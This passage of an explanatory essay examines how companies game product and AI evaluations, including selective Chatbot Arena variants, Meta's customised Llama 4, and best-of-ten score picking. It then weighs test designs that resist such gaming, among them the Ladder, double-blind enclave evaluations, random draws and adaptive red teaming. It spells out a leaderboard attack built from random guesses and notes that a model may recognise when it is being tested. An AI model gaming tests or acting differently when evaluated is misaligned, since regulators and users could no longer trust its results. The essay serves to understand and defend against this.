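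A breached procedure therefore removes a reason to believe that the product is good, but it does not prove that the product is bad. The regulator then has to get that evidence another way. In Japan that meant testing the cars again, which was possible because crash standards specify what a car must do. A regulator that discovered a false robustness score could also retest the camera, but it would have to find the exact version of the software that the supplier had sold.

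### The best of ten tries

A company can follow every procedure with the right product and still publish a misleading result if it tests repeatedly and shows only the best score. If the random errors follow a bell curve, as in the earlier worked model, the average best score from n independent tries is

true quality + cₙ × standard error,

where cₙ depends only on the number of tries. For ten tries it is about 1.54. The product hasn't improved at all, and each individual test was unbiased.

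Under the hypothetical camera rule, a system with a true detection rate of 94 per cent for pedestrians should fail. If each attempt uses a new random set of 1,000 pedestrian images, the standard error of the system's score is about 0.75 percentage points.

| Independent tries | Lead of the best, in standard errors | Average best score | Chance that at least one try reaches 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 94.0% | 10% |
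| 2 | 0.56 | 94.4% | 19% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 94.9% | 41% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 95.2% | 65% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 95.7% | More than 99% |

A supplier gains less from choosing among several tries if they share the same images, because their errors then partly coincide. Running an identical model on identical images usually produces the same score every time, so the supplier has nothing to choose from.

Celotex also selected favourable measurements of how well its foam insulated. The European standard required it to declare a value that at least 90 per cent of its production would meet, and to test at least once a day. From 2009 or earlier, Celotex took several measurements each day, kept the most favourable and concealed this from its auditors. According to an internal memorandum, staff had to "avoid an auditor finding evidence" of the selection.

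AI developers can choose among several results for the same model. The Decoder describes an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation, in which changing the software that controls an AI agent moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench by up to 11 percentage points. A developer that tries several such set-ups may have good reason to report the best one, since customers could use it too, but readers can judge the score only if they know which set-ups the developer tried.

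### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 50 points above another should win about 57 per cent of their contests, leaving ties aside.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined data on about two million of these contests. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased models under false names and could publish the rating of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. No academic laboratory tested any during that period. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a competitor with its own models on the site.

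*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much repeated submission could help by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model on a public leaderboard. One received a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena, the company that ran the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference was within ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, because the stated margins imply a standard error of about 11 points, so two identical models would typically differ by about 12. But a company that can choose which rating to publish can exploit this noise. Publishing the higher rating of two identical copies would add about six points on average, and publishing the highest of 27 would add about 21.

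More votes reduce the error. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and pointed out that the gain fades as new votes arrive. Pooling those 3,000 votes with 2,000 new ones would shrink an 11-point gain to 6.6, and counting only the new votes would remove it immediately.

Singh and colleagues' simulations produced larger gains, but two figures in their paper, about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 from twenty, are hard to reconcile. The first would require the variants' ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second only about 27. LMArena's complaint that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily therefore seems fair. The bias is clearly upward, but on the real leaderboard it was probably nearer to LMArena's estimate when the variants were almost equally good.

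When variants really differ, choosing the one with the highest score also produces a better model, at least in the opinion of the site's users. If the true ratings and the errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the top score among ten variants will be about 22 points above the average, and half of that lead will be real. LMArena considers such selection a benefit of the site. Singh and colleagues worry that companies select for the habits of its voters and neglect general quality.

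They also fine-tuned a model on different amounts of data from the site. When this data made up 70 per cent of the training mixture, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live site. The result is still evidence that a company can prepare for this style of question, and companies with more models on the site can collect more examples.

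The two sides disagreed about whether the private tests were secret. A year before the dispute, Willison (2024) quoted a published policy that allowed anonymous tests of unreleased models. The quoted text doesn't mention testing several variants, and LMArena promised in its reply to state explicitly that all providers could test more than one. The basic practice was public, but a small company could have read the policy without realising how much its competitors were using it.

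### The Llama 4 that people could not download

Meta also submitted a different model from the one it released. In April 2025 it advertised a high rating for Llama 4 Maverick, which had reached second place on LMArena, but the tested version had the word "Experimental" in its name. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In published examples, it gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons (The Decoder, 2025).

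The site then tested the downloadable model. It came below several older competitors, and TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked 32nd. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. But Meta hadn't warned readers that the result didn't apply to the model they could download. The votes were genuine, just as the Celotex wall did pass its second fire test.

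Under Arena's published policy (2026), companies may still test several private variants and receive the results privately. Arena marks a newly released model's rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which deals with much of the statistical bias. A company that wants a rating shortly before public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, or Arena removes the model. Arena hasn't adopted Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, to publish the scores of all variants, so outsiders still can't count how many variants a company tested before releasing a leading model.

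### When the tested company chooses the tester

A regulator could require a company to report every result for a product whose design is fixed and still receive false numbers if the tester depends on that company for work. In England, builders could choose between council inspectors and private ones such as the National House Building Council (NHBC). Kingspan's K15 foam had passed the wall test once, in 2005, and Kingspan later changed the foam's formula. By late 2013, senior technical staff at NHBC knew that the foam was combustible and suitable for tall buildings only in a wall identical to the one tested. NHBC continued to approve it in other walls.

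An NHBC manager told the Grenfell inquiry that NHBC had asked whether there was any point in rejecting K15 when council inspectors would probably approve it. The inquiry concluded that NHBC wanted to placate customers and manufacturers at the expense of safety. Inspectors competed for work, so a strict one risked losing customers to the others.

The inquiry recommended that a single construction regulator certify products itself, publish the supporting test results with each certificate and receive each product's full test history. In February 2025 the British government accepted all 58 of the inquiry's recommendations, some only in principle. It agreed to create the regulator but didn't want it to test or certify products, because that would create a new conflict of interest. The government began consulting on detailed plans in December 2025, and the regulator's main powers depend on legislation.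 In 2018 England had already stopped relying on the wall test for new blocks of flats over 18 metres, by banning most combustible materials from their external walls.

The best evidence on the effects of changing who chooses and pays the tester comes from Gujarat, India, where many factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group continued to choose and pay its own auditors. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

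Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements put the share at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings lay just below the limit. In the reformed group, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Some auditors worked for factories in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly only for the factories in the reformed group, so differences between auditors can't explain the result.

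Pollution from factories in the reformed group also fell by 0.21 of a standard deviation compared with the other group, and the largest cuts came from the worst polluters. Accurate measurement therefore gave factories a new reason to become cleaner. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the reformed group received nearly all of them together. It also took place in a single state, where the regulator was willing to punish serious violations.

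### Who pays the AI evaluators

AI evaluation in 2026 often resembles Gujarat's old system, because evaluators sign contracts with the developers whose models they test and depend on them for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, said evaluators had told her that they had to be careful because they wanted developers "to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

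In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws, one setting standards for organisations that employ AI evaluators and one creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether the most advanced developers should have to accept evaluators inside their companies, and on standards for an adequate audit. A registry could help an authority exclude evaluators with a bad record, but it doesn't by itself stop a developer from choosing the most lenient registered evaluator.

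Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Gujarat's reform had such a fund, but it also took the choice of auditor away from the factories and checked the auditors' readings. Nobody knows whether the fund would have worked without those changes.

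The problem is harder for AI because an evaluator needs the developer's permission to retest an unreleased model, whereas an engineer in Gujarat could return to a chimney and measure it again. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff and to let evaluators decide what to publish. Two groups that tested the same model with this access could check each other's work. But the letter asks developers to cooperate voluntarily, so a developer could still refuse to readmit an evaluator who had embarrassed it.

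Random assignment would also be harder for the most advanced models, which have only a handful of developers and few evaluators who understand them. It looks more practical for ordinary perception systems, where many laboratories could run the same robustness test. In most cases where a biometric system needs an outside assessment, the EU's AI Act currently lets the provider choose any of the notified bodies instead.

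## Test designs that keep scores informative

Assigning laboratories at random stops suppliers from picking a lenient one, but even a strict laboratory learns little from a test the supplier has rehearsed. A regulator can make rehearsal less useful by hiding the test images, drawing new conditions for each product, or letting assessors invent their own attacks. It can also check products after sale and rely less on any one score. All of these designs have drawbacks, and suppliers can find ways to get around them.

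### Hidden tests and what repeated tries reveal

Suppliers can't memorise test images they never see, but every score they get back contains a little information about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* that a contestant can exploit this without building a model, because participants in the Kaggle-style contests they studied submit only a list of predicted labels.

Suppose each item has one of two labels. An attacker submits many lists of random guesses, and by luck about half score slightly above 50 per cent. The attacker keeps those lists and takes a majority vote among them on each item, which adds up their small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random lists, the combined list would score about 61 per cent on those labels but still only 50 per cent on any others. When Blum and Hardt simulated such an attack, the usual kind of leaderboard soon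 gave a badly inflated score.

Their remedy, the Ladder, compares each submission with the participant's best so far. If the new one is better by more than a set margin, the participant sees its score, and otherwise the old score stays. One version calculates the margin from the data as

s/√n,

where n is the number of test items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item difference in errors between the two submissions. For example, a camera system finds 940 of 1,000 pedestrians, and a new version gives a different result on 40 of the images. The margin is then about 0.63 percentage points. If the new version finds 942 pedestrians, the supplier still sees 94.0. If it finds 950, the supplier sees 95.0.

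With exact scores, an attacker who makes k submissions against a test set of n examples can cause an error that grows roughly as √(k/n). Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error grows no faster than ((log k)/n)^(1/3). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the error with exact scores by ten and the Ladder's bound by about 1.26. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard. That contest had little overfitting to correct, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does no harm. The evidence that it helps comes from the proof and the simulated attack.

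The Ladder may also explain why years of repeated submissions caused so little overfitting in most Kaggle contests. Blum and Hardt point out that people who use a test only to check whether a new version clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

A supplier can weaken the Ladder by submitting under several names. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed to keep the error within a fixed limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. The laboratory would need ten times as many images for a supplier with ten subsidiaries, so a regulator should count attempts by corporate group. Hiding the images also does not stop a supplier from training on the fog program.

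### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

An authority can buy a car camera, test it offline and keep it afterwards, so the test images never reach the supplier. Large AI models usually run on their developer's own computers, so an outside evaluator has to send the developer the test questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested.

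*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot, announced by Google DeepMind in August 2026, in which neither the model's developer nor the evaluators had to reveal their secrets. AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, tested the Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model on unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software that coordinated the exchange.

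The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's operator can't read it. The process had four main steps:

1. The enclave's chip signed a fingerprint of all the software running on it, with a secret key that the manufacturer had built in.
2. Each party compared that fingerprint with the fingerprint of publicly available code that it, or someone it trusted, had checked.
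3. The developer sent in the model and the evaluator sent in the prompts, both over encrypted connections. Each party had to approve the other's code. If part of the code was secret, the software let that part use only functions that can't send data out.
4. The enclave ran the test, sent the overall results to the evaluator and shut down.

Trask and colleagues report that the extra computing was less than 5 per cent. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 trial by Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute that used only public material. The 2026 pilot was the first to protect both a company's real model and another organisation's real test.

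The protection fails only if the cloud operator and the chip manufacturer work together, or if someone finds a flaw in the software. In the pilot, Google owned the model and operated the cloud, so an evaluator who distrusted Google had to rely on the chip manufacturers not to help it. A cloud with no link to the developer would have given stronger assurance.

The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can keep a test secret from each other, but it doesn't show whether the test is valid. MLCommons warns that its prompts are artificial and that a good result means only that "we have not identified critical safety weaknesses". AILuminate's 12 hazard categories are public, and it comes with practice prompts, so a developer can still train for that kind of question. Encryption also can't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. In Kane's chain, secrecy protects generalisation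 to other prompts of the same kind but doesn't strengthen the extrapolation to real use.

A public body can also hold both the model and the test. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began testing models in July 2026 on closed datasets that no developer can train on. This is simpler than an enclave, but developers have to trust NIST with their models.

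### Random draws from a published space

A regulator can publish every condition it might test and still discourage narrow preparation. For the camera rule, the published conditions could include fog, rain, snow, sun angle, dirt on the lens, and the pedestrian's distance and clothing. After the supplier submits its final software, the laboratory picks combinations of these at random. The supplier can prepare for the full range of conditions, which is what the regulator wants, but gains little from preparing for any one combination.

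If a fault covers a share p of the space, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of draws | Chance of missing a fault that covers 5% | Chance of missing a fault that covers 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 60 | 5% | 55% |
| 300 | Almost zero | 5% |

These figures hold only if the camera always fails inside the faulty region. If it fails there only half the time, 60 draws miss a fault covering 5 per cent of the space about 22 per cent of the time.

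Retests weaken the design further. A camera with a fault covering 5 per cent of the test space has a 36 per cent chance of passing one test of 20 draws, but a 74 per cent chance of passing at least one of three. The regulator has to limit attempts, or require a supplier that fails a test to show what it changed before trying again.

If the laboratory draws every combination of test conditions with equal probability, it will test a pedestrian in black on an unlit road no more often than one in yellow at noon. A fault that appears at night may affect 1 per cent of the combinations but cause a much larger share of the deaths, so the laboratory should reserve a fixed number of draws for each serious hazard.

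The EU's road emissions test is the best practical precedent because it sets ranges of driving conditions instead of a fixed cycle, although it also moved the measurement from the laboratory to the road. In a similar test for cameras, a supplier could still learn the quirks of the program that generates the conditions, so some of the sampled conditions should be tested in real weather or on a track. Each of those tests costs far more than generating another image. The supplier also has no reason to work on conditions outside the published ranges.

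### Assessors who can invent attacks

Random draws are good at finding common faults, but an attacker looks for rare ones. If only one sticker pattern in a billion makes a model miss a stop sign, no realistic number of draws will find it, but someone who studies the model might. Tramèr and colleagues defeated all 13 defences they selected, which is the best evidence for letting assessors design attacks for each product.

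NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a similar benefit in tests of language models, where outside evaluators bring specialist knowledge and think of new ways to probe a system. But it also quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, on how hard it is to know whether results carry over outside the test. Inventive assessors find more faults, but they don't learn from this how often those faults will occur in use.

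Scores from free-form attacks are also hard to compare. Suppose two cameras both keep 70 per cent accuracy under a standard set of attacks. One team of assessors then reduces the first camera's accuracy to 60 per cent, and another team reduces the second's to 45. The second camera may be weaker, or its assessors may be better. If every team also attacked the same reference camera, it would help to separate the two explanations, but it would mean more work for scarce experts.

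A regulator can avoid much of the problem by using a standard test for comparison and the free attack only to look for serious faults. NIST tried a similar combination in its ARIA pilot, which evaluated seven applications from five organisations. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe three levels of testing in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*: model testing, red teaming and field testing. NIST defines model testing as confirming the capabilities the developer claims, and field testing as regular use by people in conditions close to real ones. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make the system fail. The applications were language models, but a camera authority could divide the work in the same way.

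Suppliers can weaken an adaptive assessment by restricting access, allowing too little time or choosing an inexperienced team. They can also block only the attack the assessors found. After a fix, the assessors therefore need time to repeat the old attack and look for new ones.

### Checks after the sale

No test before approval can catch a supplier who submits one product and sells another. An authority that buys cars from dealers, as IIHS does, can compare their software with the version that passed. One purchase is enough to detect a switch if every car differs from that version, but if only a tenth do, 20 random purchases would include none of them about 12 per cent of the time.

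The authority also needs to know how the camera performs on the road. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lost in Vagueness* that the AI Act requires providers to monitor their systems after deployment with tools they define during development. Each company therefore chooses how its own system is measured. A regulator could instead require every supplier to record the same event, such as a driver braking hard for a pedestrian the camera hadn't reported.

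Road data can reveal a large fault much sooner than a small one. Suppose the approval tests imply at most one missed pedestrian per million kilometres, and cars with a new software version have driven 5 million. The authority should expect no more than five misses. Twelve or more would happen by chance only about 0.5 per cent of the time, so the authority could act on that result. If the fleet is large, it could do so within weeks. A difference of 12 per cent between two suppliers might take years to establish.

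Monitoring depends on complete and accurate records. A supplier could set the recording threshold too high or blame the driver, and a camera that misses a pedestrian may also fail to record the pedestrian's presence. Police and insurance reports, along with data from other sensors in the car, would provide an independent check.

Expiry dates keep a certificate from remaining valid after its evidence is out of date. If a certificate ends after two years, the supplier has to pass newly drawn tests and any that the authority has added since. Cameras also need retesting before then if they are updated, because one update can replace the network that passed. A full retest of every update would delay urgent repairs and burden small suppliers most, so a shorter random test could cover minor changes. Because suppliers would then have a reason to call every change minor, the laboratory should decide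 which changes qualify.

### Less weight on a score that suppliers can manipulate

A regulator can also reduce gaming by making less depend on the score. In Frankel and Kartik's model, with the values used earlier, the average squared error of decisions that give the score a weight β is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the loss from paying too little attention to real differences, and the second is the effect of gaming.

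| Weight on the score | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 1 |
| 0.59 (best) | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (where repeated re-estimation settles) | 0.32 |
| 1 (take it at face value) | 1 |

A decision-maker who takes the score at face value does no better than one who ignores it. The best weight is hard to maintain. Once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, fresh data would appear to justify about 0.74, and a regulator who raised the weight to match would set off more gaming. Frankel and Kartik note that a company in a competitive market can't easily keep its weight low, because rivals that use the data fully would gain an advantage. A regulator, however, can write the lower weight into a rule.

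A pass mark works against this advice, because a tiny change in a score near the mark can decide whether the authority grants a certificate. The authority could make the consequences more gradual, for example by granting certificates that last one, two or three years depending on the score. It could also require several kinds of evidence, each with its own minimum, so that a good score in fog can't make up for a bad one in snow. Setting several minimums would lead to more wrongful refusals, however. If a good camera has a 5 per cent chance of failing each of five independent tests, it has a 23 per cent chance of failing at least one.

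Frankel and Kartik also cite Braverman and Garg, who argue that partly random decisions can improve accuracy and reduce the burden of manipulation. But few courts would accept a decision to refuse a certificate at random.

### The right to know the rule

A company that may lose its market if it fails a test is entitled to know what the test requires. If the items are secret, the company may not know what to build, and after a failure it can't check the result or mount a serious appeal. Outsiders can't check the test for mistakes either. American bank regulators have faced these objections for years.

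Every year, the US Federal Reserve estimates how much large banks would lose in an imaginary recession. The result helps determine how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses. According to *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a Duke University blog post, the Fed gave only a broad description of its models until 2018. In 2019 it began to disclose more about certain equations and to show how the models worked on hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still didn't fully reveal the models.

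*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) uses a theoretical model to examine whether a regulator should reveal how it calculates banks' losses. Banks game the test if they know the method, but if it is secret they may avoid socially beneficial investments for fear of failing. The regulator can remove that fear by making the test easier, yet some disclosure may still be best, for instance if capital shortfalls don't do much harm. A camera supplier might likewise avoid a promising new sensor because it can't predict how a secret test would score the sensor. But failing to detect a pedestrian does great harm, which by the same logic weakens the case for revealing the test itself.

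Keeping a test secret can also hide its flaws. In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec complains that little is known about the accuracy of the regulators' models because outsiders cannot verify them. He uses data from the 2008 crisis to show how inaccurate models could misdirect banks' resources.

The Fed has recently moved much further towards openness, with changes it proposed in 2025. In February the Federal Reserve (2026) settled the 2026 scenarios after publishing them for comment. It also froze capital requirements until 2027 so that it could first correct any faults the public found in its models. The June results, which showed that all 32 banks had stayed above their minimum (Federal Reserve, 2026), therefore did not affect how much capital the banks had to hold.

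The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the changes on 30 September. It will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models, and from 2028 it will average each bank's two latest results. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board voted 6–1. Michael Barr, who opposed the rules, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and leave it without credibility (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*). The first test with the revised models takes place in 2027, so nobody yet knows whether banks will use the new information mainly to correct errors or to fit their portfolios to the models.

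One of the new rules makes it harder for banks to fit their holdings to the test. The Fed will test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks each year and count the larger loss. A bank that has arranged its holdings to survive one shock may still do badly in the other.

For a camera, the regulator can publish the requirement and keep the test items secret. Learner drivers likewise know what the examiner will assess but not which junctions they will meet. The regulator would publish the possible test conditions, the probability of each, the scoring method and the pass mark. A supplier could then run the same kind of test and estimate its chance of passing. If the rule allows at most six failures in 300 random draws from these conditions, a camera that fails in 1 per cent of conditions will pass about 97 per cent of the time, and one that fails in 5 per cent will pass less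 than 1 per cent of the time.

Random draws also make appeals possible. The laboratory can record the random number that generated the conditions and give it to the supplier after the test, so another laboratory can repeat the same draws. Appeals are harder with hidden footage, because disclosing it makes it unusable for later tests. A second laboratory could check the result under confidentiality, and the authority could publish and replace part of the footage each year.

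Adaptive attacks are the hardest tests to disclose to suppliers in advance, because a regulator can't publish an attack that nobody has invented. But it can publish the threat model and the assessors' budget of time and money, and count an attack only if a second team can reproduce it. Suppliers would still face some uncertainty, but much less than they face from real attackers.

Article 15 has no thresholds, and Tamponi and colleagues point out that copyright restricts access to the standards meant to fill the gap. At present, these are bigger obstacles to legal certainty in Europe than secrecy is. Tamponi and colleagues argue that a robustness rule has to specify both what must remain stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. Suppliers would learn far more from a published space of test conditions than from the current law, even if the conditions drawn from it stayed secret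 until test day.

### A specimen protocol for a camera certificate

The following protocol combines these designs for the invented camera rule. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real authority would have to base them on accident data and test costs.

1. The authority publishes the requirement: the camera must report a pedestrian early enough for the car to stop, in six groups of conditions (darkness, fog, rain, snow, low sun and a dirty lens). It also publishes the probability of each condition, the scoring program and a set of practice images.
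2. The supplier submits a final software version and states where and when customers may use it. The authority records a fingerprint of the software and assigns a laboratory at random, which it pays from a common fund.
3. The laboratory takes the camera from the production line and only then draws 300 conditions, 50 from each group. It stages some of them on a track or in real weather. The camera passes with no more than six failures overall and no more than three in any group.
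4. The laboratory runs a hidden set of real bad-weather footage on an offline device that it keeps. The supplier learns only whether the camera passed. All companies in the same group share two attempts a year.
5. A separate team gets full access to the model for ten working days and looks for attacks within a published threat model. It also attacks a reference camera. A dangerous attack that a second team can reproduce blocks approval until the supplier fixes the fault and the team has searched again.
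6. The authority requires a pass in every part and publishes the detailed results, including failed attempts.
7. After approval, the authority buys cars from dealers to check their software, and collects reports of missed pedestrians in a fixed format. Every update that changes the camera's behaviour gets at least 60 new random draws.
8. The certificate expires after two years. Renewal requires new draws, new hidden footage and a review of the road data.
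9. A supplier who fails receives the random number behind the draws and written reasons, and can ask a second laboratory to repeat the test.

The limit of three failures per group would have a more than 99 per cent chance of catching a camera that fails in a fifth of snow conditions, but only about a 75 per cent chance of catching one that fails in a tenth. A stricter limit would reject more good cameras.

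| Design | Problem it addresses | Main cost | How a supplier can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test with limited feedback | Memorised images | Harder to check and appeal | Submit under several names, or train on the same kind of image |
| Double-blind test | Leaks between developer and evaluator | Special hardware and software | Train on the published categories |
| Random draws | Tuning to a few known conditions | Many tests, some outdoors | Neglect whatever the space leaves out, or retest until lucky |
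| Adaptive attacks | Defences that stop only known attacks | Scarce experts, results hard to compare | Restrict access, or fix only the attack found |
| Checks after sale, with expiry | Special specimens, later changes and poor road performance | Purchases, data collection and repeated tests | Under-report incidents, or call updates minor |
| Several measures with separate minimums | Neglect of untested qualities | More good products refused | Prepare for each test separately |
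| Less weight on one score | High rewards for gaming | Some real differences ignored | Game a little, or press for more weight |
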